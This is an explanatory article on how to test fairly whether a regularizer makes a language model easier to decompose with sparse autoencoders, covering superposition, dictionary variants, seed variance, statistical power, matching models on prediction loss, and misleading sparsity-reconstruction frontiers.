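# Measuring Whether a Trained Model Has Become Easier to Decompose

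## What it means to say a model has become easier to decompose

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's outputs by working out what its internal parts compute. A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, and each layer computes a new list from the old. These lists are called activation vectors. Inspecting their numbers one at a time usually reveals little, so much of the work starts with a decomposition, which rewrites each vector as a sum of a few parts that a person can understand separately.

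Most researchers take the trained model as given and try to improve the decomposition. Others train the model with a regularizer, a penalty or constraint meant to shape the model's internals so that a later decomposition works better. To show that the regularizer worked, they compare the model with a control trained the same way but without it. This comparison is difficult, partly because "easier to decompose" can mean at least three different things.

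### Features, directions and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents and uses, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote the activation vector as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where x₁, x₂ and so on are the values of the features present and each W is one feature's direction. They were less sure how to define a feature. They considered three definitions and worked with the one that calls a feature a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. The loose definition matters in practice because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a decomposition against.

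A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network that can tolerate a little interference between features can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a very small network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network stored only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

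Superposition helps only when features are rarely active together, as the pentagon shows. Its neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 also produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour. A small negative bias followed by a ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero, removes those readings. But if two features two places apart are active together, the false reading on the feature between them is 0.62, which is too large for the same bias to remove.

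It also explains why single neurons are hard to interpret. A neuron corresponds to one coordinate axis. With five features and two axes, most features must have some component along each axis, so each neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated features. In a larger toy network, with 100 features and 40 neurons, Elhage and colleagues found that every neuron responded to a single feature when features were always active, and that every neuron was highly polysemantic when each feature was active one time in a thousand. They were cautious about how much of this carries over to real networks. There is even less reason to look at single axes in a transformer's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, because one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that read it, and have the same model.

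### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a large unknown set, one can try to learn the set. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), also called a dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for these dictionaries, give its standard form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

h = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dh + c

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

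The encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix E, adds a bias b and sets negative results to zero. The result is the sparse code h, whose entries are called latents. It has many more entries than x, but most are zero on any given token. The decoder multiplies each active latent by its own column of D, then adds the results and a bias c to give the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises L, the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the latents' values. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with 73,728 latents on the language model Gemma-2-2B, 32 times the width of its activations. Between 80 and 320 of these latents were active on an average token.

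The columns of D must have a fixed length. Otherwise, training could halve every latent and double every column, which would halve the sparsity penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) normalise the dictionary for this reason in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

The common kinds of SAE differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

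- A ReLU SAE is the standard form above, with a penalty on the size of the latents.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the others to zero, which, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, point out, controls sparsity directly. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so that some tokens can use more latents than others.
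- A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a learned threshold, below which its value is zero and above which it passes through unchanged.
- A Matryoshka SAE changes the loss: nested portions of the dictionary, from a small core to the full set, must each reconstruct the input without the rest, which pushes general concepts into the core.

A latent is not the same thing as a feature. Cunningham and colleagues hope that for every feature direction g in the network, there is a dictionary direction f with f ≈ g. The loss L doesn't contain g. It rewards accurate reconstruction from few latents, which they hope will produce matching directions. One of their examples shows that the match can be unclear. They found a latent that fires on some apostrophes, and removing it mainly makes the model less likely to predict a following "s". Other latents fire on the apostrophes in words like "they'll" and "don't".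 We can't tell from the dictionary whether the model has one apostrophe feature or several.

### Changing the model

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to deal with superposition: train models that have none, find the feature directions after training, or combine the two by training models with less superposition, "which are then easier to decompose". They also argued that a small reduction in superposition should barely raise the loss, because ordinary training should settle at a level where slightly more or slightly less makes almost no difference. A large reduction should raise it more, because superposition lets a model behave as though it were much bigger.

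The regularizers now in use fall roughly into three groups. Activation sparsity regularizers penalise the size of activations or the number of active neurons. In the toy networks, an L1 penalty on the hidden layer removed superposition but raised the loss. Weight sparsity regularizers limit the number of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, until only about one weight in a thousand remained in their sparsest models. They also allowed only about one in four activations to be nonzero, so their models combine both regularizers. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, unlike the weights of dense models.

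The last group adds a dictionary's loss to the model's. *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, a LessWrong post, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) alongside a four-layer model trained on Shakespeare and let the SAE losses shape the model's weights. It then discarded those SAEs and trained new ones, to show that the model itself had changed. At an equal number of active latents, the new SAEs usually damaged the model's predictions less than SAEs for the control models did, though one layer gave unreliable results.

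### Three readings of the claim

That experiment measured fit. The same dictionary method, applied to both models, reconstructs the regularized model's activations better or with fewer latents. Researchers usually report fit using L0 (the average number of latents active per token), explained variance (the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction reproduces) and the frontier (the curve of the best reconstruction at each L0).

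A stronger claim is that recovery has improved, meaning that the latents now match the model's real features more closely. Most readers take a better fit to mean this, but it is the hardest claim to check because the real features are unknown.

The remaining claim, about use, is that a person or a tool can predict the model's behaviour better or change it more precisely. For example, Gao and colleagues traced a circuit, the small part of a model that performs one task, in one of their weight-sparse models. They found that the model judges how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The average gets weaker as the text gets longer, so they predicted that the model would fail on long lists. It did, and so did similarly capable dense models. This supports the claim, but only narrowly, because they worked through just three tasks by hand, chosen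 because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher roughly a day.

Fit can improve without any improvement in recovery or use. Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case, a dictionary of unlimited size with one latent active at a time. It could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly by storing a separate entry for each, but it would be a lookup table that explains nothing.

Experiments have produced less extreme cases. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. Four kinds of SAE all reached an explained variance of 0.71, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered between 7 and 9%. Recovery may be easier or harder with real activations, but this result shows that a good fit doesn't guarantee good recovery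 of the true directions.

Fine-tuning a model can make a dictionary's reconstructions work better in it without making its activations easier to decompose. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) kept a trained dictionary fixed and fine-tuned the language model around it. Replacing a model's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction normally makes its predictions worse, and the fine-tuning reduced this degradation by 30 to 55%. Some runs adapted only the layers after the dictionary, so the activations entering the dictionary and all its latents stayed the same. The later layers had become better at using the reconstruction, but the activations were no easier to decompose. In a separate run that adapted all the layers, probing and steering improved while scores for how well a language model can describe the latents stayed about the same, so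 latents can become more useful without becoming easier to describe.

A decomposition can be better even if it fits slightly worse. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, Matryoshka dictionaries fitted a little worse than their rivals but separated concepts considerably better. Even if we recovered every feature, we would still have to explain how the features connect. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, argue that superposition also causes interference in the weights, and that this interference is a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining the whole model.

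### Why two models are harder to compare than two dictionaries

When researchers compare two dictionaries on one model, the activations, the features to find, and the model's capability are the same for both. Any difference in score therefore comes from the dictionaries and their training.

A regularizer can change the scale of a model's activations, or concentrate their variance in a few directions that any dictionary would capture. Reconstruction errors are then no longer comparable between models trained with and without the regularizer.

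The features may differ too. Elhage and colleagues describe their L1 penalty as killing features below a certain threshold of importance. A dictionary trained on what is left has less to reconstruct and will probably fit better, even though the model has become simpler rather than clearer. The LessWrong post raises a related worry about its own result: several features could merge into each latent. Suppose the control model has separate directions for "French" and "legal text", and the regularized model represents both along one direction. A dictionary then needs one latent where it needed two. L0 falls, the error stays the same, and the latent is harder to interpret than either of the two it replaced. The post reports no sign of this in the latents examined.

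The most familiar complication is that models can differ in capability. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed model size, sparser weights make a model easier to interpret but worse at predicting text, so they compared sparse and dense models with similar pretraining loss. That is a sensible precaution, but two models with the same average loss can be good at different things, so they may still have different features.

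### Gameable metrics

A metric is gameable if it can improve, through optimization or by accident, when the property it is meant to measure has not improved. Calling a metric gameable does not imply that anyone has been dishonest.

Optimization is the easier case to recognise. A dictionary loss in the training objective rewards low reconstruction error and a low sparsity penalty, and training will find any easy way to lower them. One way is to shrink the activations. Halving their size without changing their directions cuts the squared error to a quarter. To prevent this, the LessWrong post divides the reconstruction error by the size of the activations. It leaves the sparsity term undivided, though, and that term still falls as activations shrink if the decoder's columns keep their length. People also optimize metrics. The post reports choosing the strength of the regularizer to amplify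 its effect, which is reasonable in a first demonstration but makes the size of the improvement a poor guide to what a typical setting would give.

A metric can improve by accident, even when nobody is optimizing for it. Gao and colleagues found that making weights sparser also made residual-stream activations sparser as a side effect. Any score that rewards sparse activations would probably rise in such a model. The rise might reflect cleaner features or features that have disappeared, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. Keeping a metric out of training and tuning protects it from optimization but not from accidental improvement, because a regularizer can remove rare features even if nobody is trying to raise the score.

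## Setting up a fair comparison with an unregularized model

A regularized model and its control can get different scores because of the regularizer, but also because of chance in training, unequal capability, or dictionary settings that suit one model better than the other. A fair comparison rules out as many of these other explanations as possible, and much of that work happens before anyone computes a score. The Shakespeare experiment on LessWrong is small enough to describe in full and involves most of the difficulties.

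### Lai and Heimersheim's experiment

Peter Lai and Stefan Heimersheim wrote *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, which LessWrong dates to 28 January 2025. They trained a small version of the language model GPT-2 to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. It had 4 layers, and its activation vectors were 64 numbers long. They placed an SAE before and after every layer, which makes five positions, and trained the model and the SAEs together on this loss:

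loss = P + (1/n) Σᵢ (λᵢRᵢ/‖Xᵢ‖ + Sᵢ)

P is the ordinary prediction loss and n is the number of layers. At position i, Rᵢ is the SAE's reconstruction loss, Sᵢ is its sparsity loss, ‖Xᵢ‖ is the size of the activations, and λᵢ is a coefficient that sets how much reconstruction counts. The target was about 10 active latents per character.

Dividing Rᵢ by ‖Xᵢ‖ is meant to stop training from shrinking the activations. If Rᵢ is the squared error, this only partly works, because halving the activations still halves the ratio.

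After training, Lai and Heimersheim set these SAEs aside and trained new ones, at a range of settings, on the regularized models and on unregularized models. They measured L0 and how much the prediction loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the true activations. Their charts show averages over what they call ten independently trained pairs of models and SAEs. At an L0 of about 50, the average rise in loss was smaller for the regularized models at every position. The improvement was reliable at most positions, but at layer 3 regularization usually helped and occasionally made the new SAEs worse. The regularized models also did better when reconstructions replaced the activations at all positions at once.

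Each latent might now combine several features, a possibility the paper raises but does not rule out. The researchers saw no sign of this while working with the features, but that is an informal impression, and they reported no test that would have detected merging.

### Fix the metrics and their directions

An evaluator should begin by writing down which metrics will decide the question and which way each one should move if the regularizer works. The right direction is not always obvious, so without a prediction made in advance, almost any change can count as a success. For example, if a dictionary uses more of its latents on the regularized model than on the control, someone hoping for a good result could say that the model has finer features, and if it uses fewer, they could say that the model has become simpler.

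Running more tests raises the chance of a false positive. Three metrics at each of Lai and Heimersheim's five positions would make 15 tests. If the regularizer did nothing and the tests were independent, there would be about a 54% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), a tutorial on comparing reinforcement-learning algorithms, recommends correcting for this. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, but with 15 tests the threshold falls to 0.33%, and meeting it takes a large effect or many models. It is usually better to name one main metric, averaged over layers, and treat the rest as supporting evidence.

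Evaluators also need to choose the regularizer's strength before the main experiment. They can try several strengths on a few pilot models, choose one, and then train new models for the results they report. If they report the pilot models instead, the results include any luck that made the chosen strength look best. Dropping disappointing runs has the same effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports that published results in its field often came from the best few of several trials.

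### Train several models of each kind

A neural network's initial weights and the order of its training data are random. Both depend on a seed, the number that starts the random number generator, so two models that differ only in their seed will usually get somewhat different scores on any metric.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish conclusions about one trained model from conclusions about the procedure that produced it. To support conclusions about the procedure, they trained the language model BERT 25 times with different initial weights and data orders. The claim that a regularizer makes models easier to decompose is also about a procedure, so the sample size is the number of trained models. A study with one regularized model and one control has a sample of one in each group, however many tokens or latents it examines.

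A single model supplies so much data that it's easy to overlook the need for repeated training runs. *MetaSAEs* (2026), which adds a penalty to the training of a dictionary rather than a model, reports an average interpretability score of 0.248 for latents in a dictionary trained with the penalty and 0.230 for latents in one trained without it. The p-value is 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, but it treats pairs of latents as the sample, and only 51.6% of the pairs favour the penalty. This is strong evidence that these two dictionaries differ on average. It doesn't show whether the difference would recur if both dictionaries were trained again, because all the latents in a dictionary share the same training run.

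Measuring one model more thoroughly doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an evaluator trains m models in each arm and k dictionaries on each model. If V is the variance between models and W is the variance between dictionaries on the same model, the variance of the arm's average score is

(V + W/k) / m

Training more dictionaries per model reduces only W/k. With m = 1, the full variance between models remains even after training a hundred dictionaries. Using more evaluation text doesn't lower that variance either, since it reduces only measurement noise.

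Even five models per arm can mislead. Colas and colleagues compared a reinforcement-learning program with itself, treating it as two algorithms with five seeds each, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* had already shown something similar by running one algorithm ten times and splitting the runs into two groups of five (p = 0.0016). Scores for language models may vary less from seed to seed, since reinforcement learning is known for noisy results. But the occasional reversals at layer 3 suggest that the variation was not negligible in Lai and Heimersheim's models, and a study with one pair of models could have found either result there.

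### How many models are enough

The answer depends on two numbers: D, the smallest difference between the arms that would matter, and s, the standard deviation of the score across seeds. With n models per arm, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level requires the observed difference to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For a real difference to pass that test 80% of the time, which is the usual target, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So D must equal 2.80 × s√(2/n), and solving for n gives

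n ≈ 15.7 s²/D²

Suppose that splicing a dictionary into the control raises its prediction loss by 0.10, and the evaluator wants to detect a fall of 0.02 in that increase. If the score varies by 0.02 from seed to seed, then s = D and the formula gives 16 models per arm, or 32 in total. Detecting a fall of 0.01 would take 63 per arm, because halving the effect quadruples the number of models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning for language models, makes the same calculation with a seed standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per arm, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99.

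With ten models per arm, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.25 times the seed standard deviation. That is enough to detect a large effect, but a smaller one could easily go unnoticed at a noisy layer.

The formula slightly underestimates the number of models needed because it treats s as known. A t-test, which estimates s from the data, needs about one more model per arm in the 16-model case. A bad estimate of s is a bigger danger. Colas and colleagues show that an unlucky five-run pilot study could put the standard deviation at 0.6 when it is really 1, which would lead an evaluator to plan 7 runs per arm instead of the 17 needed. They recommend 20 pilot runs and a final sample larger than the formula requires. Few people can afford that many runs with large language models, but many can with models the size of Lai and Heimersheim's, which is a good reason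 to start with small models.

Pairing can reduce the number of models the evaluator needs to train. The evaluator gives one regularized model and one control the same initial weights and data order, then analyses the difference in scores within each pair. If the two scores have a correlation of r across pairs, the required number of pairs is 15.7(1 − r)s²/D². A correlation of 0.5 would reduce 16 pairs to 8. The correlation is hard to predict, because a regularizer that acts from the first training step may soon erase the effect of a shared starting point. Sellam and colleagues use pairing when both models start from the same pretrained checkpoint, and assume a correlation of zero when there is no natural pairing. That assumption is cautious unless the real correlation is negative.

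Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's t-test, which allows the two arms to have different variances. This matters because a regularizer could easily change how much scores vary. The main alternative is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results. Sellam and colleagues developed a version that resamples both the models and the test examples, so its uncertainty estimate reflects both. It suits a collection of 25 models better than a handful. Colas and colleagues found that a simpler bootstrap gave false positives about 10% of the time with small samples, twice the intended rate, and they advise against using it with sample sizes below 20.

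### Match the models on prediction loss

A weak model can look easy to decompose because it represents so little. For example, a model that predicts the next character of Shakespeare from only the current one would have only a few dozen distinct activation vectors at each layer, one per character. A dictionary with one latent for each vector could reconstruct them perfectly with an L0 of 1, and splicing in the reconstructions would not raise the loss. The model would score better on these measures than a good language model, even though it predicts text poorly.

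A regularizer that removes rare features causes a milder version of the same problem. Giving both models the same compute doesn't prevent this, since the regularized model may learn less from it.

A better check is to plot each metric against prediction loss on text that none of the models saw in training. Unregularized controls of several sizes give one curve, which shows how the metric changes with capability alone. Regularized models trained at several strengths give a second curve. The gap between the curves at the same loss is the gain that capability can't explain.

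For example, suppose the control has a loss of 1.50 and splicing in a dictionary raises it by 0.10. The regularized model has a loss of 1.55, and splicing raises it by only 0.07, which is 30% less. If splicing also adds 0.07 to the loss of a smaller control that starts at 1.55, the regularizer has done no better than shrinking the model. If it adds 0.09 to the smaller control's loss, 0.02 of the apparent 0.03 improvement remains after matching for loss.

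Gao and colleagues plotted their weight-sparse transformers this way, with circuit size on one axis and pretraining loss on the other. Changing the sparsity improved one and worsened the other, but making the models larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both. Comparing one sparse model with one dense model would have hidden this difference, because two points can't show whether the trade-off has improved or the models just sit at different points along the same one.

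Evaluators often can't match a control to the regularized model on both loss and compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that weight-sparse training currently takes much more compute than ordinary training, so a control with the same loss will have used far less. The best solution is to train two sets of controls, one with the same loss to test whether equally capable models differ in how easily they decompose, and one with the same compute to measure how much the regularizer reduces capability. Evaluators can also get a weaker control by stopping training early, but a large model stopped early may have learned different things from a small one trained to the end, so a gain that appears against only one of these is doubtful.

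Lai and Heimersheim trained the regularized models and the unregularized controls for the same number of steps at the same learning rate. The regularized models still used more compute, because the SAEs add work to every step ("quite a bit more", Lai wrote in reply to a comment). The regularized models reached a slightly lower prediction loss than the controls, so a loss of capability is unlikely to explain the gain.

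The gain may also have come partly from reduced overfitting. The Shakespeare text is so small that training had to pass over it several times, and the models easily overfitted, meaning that they learned details of the training text that don't help with new text. Lai and Heimersheim suggest that their regularizer may have reduced this. If so, the controls may have been harder to decompose because they had memorised more of the text, and any ordinary method of limiting overfitting might have produced some of the same gain. One could test this by adding controls with early stopping or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and matching them to the regularized models on held-out loss. A larger dataset would be better still. Without such a test, we can't tell how much of the gain came specifically from the SAE losses.

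### Train fresh dictionaries on both models

When the regularizer includes a dictionary, that dictionary is ready to use at the end of training, and it probably fits well. Lai said that the original SAEs were "actually quite good".

Scoring the regularized model with its original dictionary would make the comparison unfair. Only the regularized model's weights adapted to a dictionary throughout training, so some of its good fit may depend on the directions that dictionary happened to start from. A fresh dictionary starts from different directions and, like the control's, learns from activations that no longer change. If the fresh dictionary still fits the regularized model better than the control's dictionary fits the control, the improvement must be in the activations.

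Training fresh dictionaries doesn't remove every advantage the regularized model has. Lai and Heimersheim's regularizer rewarded activations that an SAE could reconstruct from few latents, and they then tested the models by training SAEs to do the same thing. Successful optimization should improve the results of that test somewhat, whether or not the features became clearer. It helps to repeat the test with a dictionary that enforces sparsity differently, such as a TopK SAE if training used an L1 penalty, but adding a metric that has no counterpart in the training loss helps more.

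### Tune the dictionaries separately, within equal limits

Training both dictionaries with identical settings can make the comparison unfair, because the same setting can affect them differently. If a regularizer halves the size of the activations, the error term in the standard SAE loss shrinks to a quarter of its size, but the sparsity term, which λ multiplies, shrinks only to half. The same λ then acts like one twice as large. The dictionary uses fewer latents and reconstructs less accurately, though the features haven't changed. Someone who looked only at L0 would wrongly conclude that the regularized model had become sparser.

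Rescaling both sets of activations to the same average size removes this problem. Other settings, such as the learning rate, may still suit one model better, so evaluators should tune them separately for each. They should give both models the same number of tuning runs and choose the best run by the same rule, using text excluded from the final scores. Otherwise, the model that was tuned more will probably look easier to decompose.

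Both dictionaries need the same number of latents, because a wider dictionary has more directions to choose from and usually reconstructs better. The models themselves can also differ in width, as in weight-sparse training, where Gao and colleagues widen a model without adding nonzero weights. The evaluator can then match either the number of latents or the ratio of latents to model width, and it is safest to report results for both. Training tokens should also match, because a dictionary that stops training too early will make its model look harder to decompose than it is. It also helps to check that both dictionaries have stopped improving.

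Finally, both sets of dictionaries need to cover the same range of L0. A dictionary with 80 active latents will normally reconstruct better than one with 40, whichever model it comes from. Comparing at a single shared L0 isn't enough, because the right value may differ between the two models, especially if the regularizer has changed how many features are active at once. A LessWrong post about the workshop paper *Sparse but Wrong* argues that L0 isn't an arbitrary choice, because a dictionary trained at the wrong L0 learns the wrong features. Lai and Heimersheim trained new SAEs at a range of settings and found the gain at an L0 of about 50, although the regularizer had aimed for 10, which is somewhat reassuring. If the two ranges don't overlap, the evaluator should train more dictionaries until they do, since extrapolating the curves would be guesswork.

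## Sparsity against reconstruction: drawing and reading the frontier

After training dictionaries on both models over the same range of L0, an evaluator usually plots how well each dictionary reconstructs the activations against how many latents it uses. The plot is easy to make and has little noise, but it is harder to interpret because a regularizer can improve the curve in several ways without making the features clearer.

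### L0, squared error and explained variance

For an evaluation text of N tokens, let xₜ be the activation vector on token t, x̂ₜ its reconstruction, and x̄ the average activation vector. Then:

L0 = (1/N) Σₜ (number of latents above zero on token t)

MSE = (1/N) Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖²

V = (1/N) Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̄‖²

explained variance = 1 − MSE/V

V is the mean squared error (MSE) from guessing the average vector every time. If V is 200 and the dictionary's MSE is 30, the explained variance is 1 − 30/200 = 0.85. A perfect dictionary scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0.

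Small differences in the calculation can spoil a comparison. Some code divides the squared error by the number of dimensions, which makes MSE look smaller for a wide model than for a narrow one. Leaving x̄ out of V gives the dictionary credit for reproducing a constant offset, and a regularizer might change the size of that offset.

### Drawing the two curves

Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several dictionaries with L0 between 20 and 200. The evaluator can set L0 directly for TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries. For ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries, the evaluator has to find a penalty λ that gives the right L0, or adjust λ during training until L0 reaches a target. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which tests dictionaries on artificial activations with known features, used the second method. Evenly spaced values of λ don't guarantee evenly spaced points on the curve.

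Suppose the sweep gives these explained variances, each averaged over several trained models:

| L0 | Control | Regularized |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 40 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 160 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

At a fixed L0 of 40, the regularizer raises explained variance from 0.78 to 0.82. At a fixed explained variance of 0.82, the regularized model needs 40 latents per token and the control needs about 59 (interpolating on a logarithmic scale between 40 and 80), so a person has about a third fewer latents to read. Both comparisons are worth reporting because, where the curves are nearly flat, a tiny difference in explained variance can correspond to a large difference in L0.

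### When the curves cross

These two curves cross at an L0 of a little over 100. The regularized model is easier to reconstruct from few latents and harder to reconstruct from many, so the evaluator shouldn't claim a general improvement. If the reversal is larger than the variation between seeds, the next question is which part of the range matters more.

The sparse end of the frontier is less trustworthy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built artificial activations from 50 orthogonal features, with 11 active on average and some tending to occur together. They trained a dictionary with an L0 of 5 and compared it with one built from the true features, also limited to 5 active latents. The trained dictionary had an MSE of 2.73 and the correct one had an MSE of 4.88, so a frontier plot would lead an evaluator to reject the correct dictionary. When too few latents can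 be active, a dictionary can reduce its error by blending features that often occur together.

A regularizer could change which features occur together. In the *SynthSAEBench* tests, strengthening the correlations between features raised explained variance but made the latents slightly worse at identifying the true features. A regularizer with the same effect would seem to make the model easier to decompose if judged by explained variance alone.

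Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real model, but similarity between decoder columns gives a rough way to rule out values that are too low. Blended latents share components, so their columns point in more similar directions. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of columns. On their artificial data, it was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and dictionaries near that point were also the best at identifying labelled concepts. Some of the curves have a wide, flat bottom, so this measure can't pinpoint the best L0.

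Karvonen and colleagues recommend L0 values up to 200, so for models of this size it makes sense to extend the sweep well beyond that. If the regularized model does better only where its dictionaries' columns have become more similar, the gain is weak evidence of clearer features.

### A precise measurement that is hard to interpret

The frontier is worth examining because reconstruction should improve if a regularizer reduces superposition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this link in *SynthSAEBench* by putting 16,384 features into spaces of 256 to 1,536 dimensions. At an L0 of 25, explained variance fell for four of the five kinds of dictionary as the features became more crowded.

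The exception was Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, each time taking the direction that best fits what is still unexplained. As crowding increased, its explained variance rose but its latents matched the true features less well. An evaluator using Matching Pursuit could therefore conclude that a regularizer had done harm when it had reduced superposition.

Reconstruction error is also unusually stable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four similar variants of the Matryoshka dictionary from three seeds each and scored them on 34 metrics. Only seven metrics told the variants apart better than chance with any confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. No non-reconstruction metric separated the dictionaries as cleanly as MSE. This makes the frontier good at detecting small changes, but a misleading improvement will be as repeatable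 as a real one. At least three kinds of change in a model can produce a misleading improvement.

### Smaller activations

Halving a model's activations doubles the effect of a fixed λ, as in the earlier example about tuning. More generally, if c multiplies every activation and the latents change in proportion, the dictionary's loss becomes

c²(‖x − x̂‖² + (λ/c)‖h‖₁)

The effective penalty is therefore λ/c.

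To see the effect on a single feature, suppose the dictionary has the right direction and the feature has strength a. The latent's best value h minimises (a − h)² + λh, so h = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, a feature of strength 10 gets a latent value of 9, and the squared error is 1, or 1% of the feature's squared strength. After halving, the strength is 5 and the latent value is 4. The squared error is still 1, which is now 4% of the squared strength. A feature of strength 1.5 gets a latent value of 0.5 before halving and zero afterwards, so L0 falls too.

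Sweeping λ solves most of this problem, because a change of scale then only moves each dictionary along the same curve of explained variance against L0. It doesn't help if the plot shows raw MSE, because halving the activations lowers the entire curve to a quarter of its height, even for a TopK dictionary, which has no λ.

Plotting explained variance avoids this, and rescaling the activations before training keeps the effect of λ from depending on their original scale. Evaluators can test their code by halving the control's activations and repeating the sweep. If the frontier moves, something in the procedure still depends on scale.

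### A few dominant directions

Explained variance doesn't depend on scale, but it does depend on how the variance is distributed. Suppose five directions are active on every token, with varying strength, and carry 80% of the variance in the control, while hundreds of sparse features share the other 20%. A regularizer strengthens the five directions until they carry 90%, but doesn't change the sparse features themselves. Five latents now explain 90% of the variance instead of 80%.

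The advantage persists further along the curve. If another 40 latents capture half of the remaining variance in each model, explained variance is 0.90 for the control and 0.95 for the regularized model. The regularized model's unexplained variance is then half the control's, although the two dictionaries have captured the sparse features equally well.

To check for this, the evaluator can find each model's top principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The evaluator then removes these from both the activations and the reconstructions and recalculates explained variance to see how well the dictionary reconstructs the rest. If the components match the five directions, explained variance in this example is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5 for the control and 0.05/0.10 = 0.5 for the regularized model, so the apparent gain disappears.

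Principal components won't line up exactly with the dominant directions, and removing them also removes a little of many sparse features, so it is best to repeat the calculation after removing, say, 1, 5 and 20 components. A gain that remains in all three cases is much more convincing than one that disappears once the first few components are removed.

### Fewer features

A model that represents fewer features is easier to reconstruct. Suppose a typical token activates 40 orthogonal features of equal strength in the control, and the regularizer removes ten of them. A perfect dictionary with an L0 of 20 captures about half the variance in the control (20/40) and two-thirds in the regularized model (20/30), even though the remaining features are no clearer than before.

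Matching the models on prediction loss catches some of this, but losing a rare feature may barely change the average loss. A more direct check is to choose some properties of the text in advance and train a linear classifier to detect each one from each model's raw activations. If detection is worse in the regularized model, that model has probably lost the feature or merged it with another. Comparing the models' prediction loss on rare words, as well as on average, may reveal other lost features.

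The classifiers should use raw activations because a dictionary can miss a feature that is present. In *SynthSAEBench*, classifiers trained on raw activations had an average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.97, while the latents of the best dictionary reached only about 0.88. The main weakness of this check is that it covers only the listed properties, so a regularizer could remove many features that nobody thought to include.

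### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

Even when the model is held fixed, dictionaries that reconstruct equally well can differ greatly in how well they recover the true features, as in the synthetic experiment by Korznikov and colleagues. They gave each dictionary favorable settings, with exactly one latent for each of the 3,200 true features and a target L0 of 20, the true average. They scored recovery by finding each true feature's largest cosine similarity with any decoder column.

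In one version, every feature was active with the same probability, 0.00625. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its strict limit on the number of active latents per token, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

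The recovery rates of 43% for TopK and 7 to 9% for the rest came from the other, more realistic version, in which feature frequencies ranged from about one token in 316,000 to one in 16. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

The distribution of frequencies explains much of this result. The range that Korznikov and colleagues used implies that the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity. A dictionary that finds only those features already captures a good part of the variance, and it can approximate some of the rest with directions that match no feature. Missing the rare features adds little to the average error, however important they are on the tokens where they occur.

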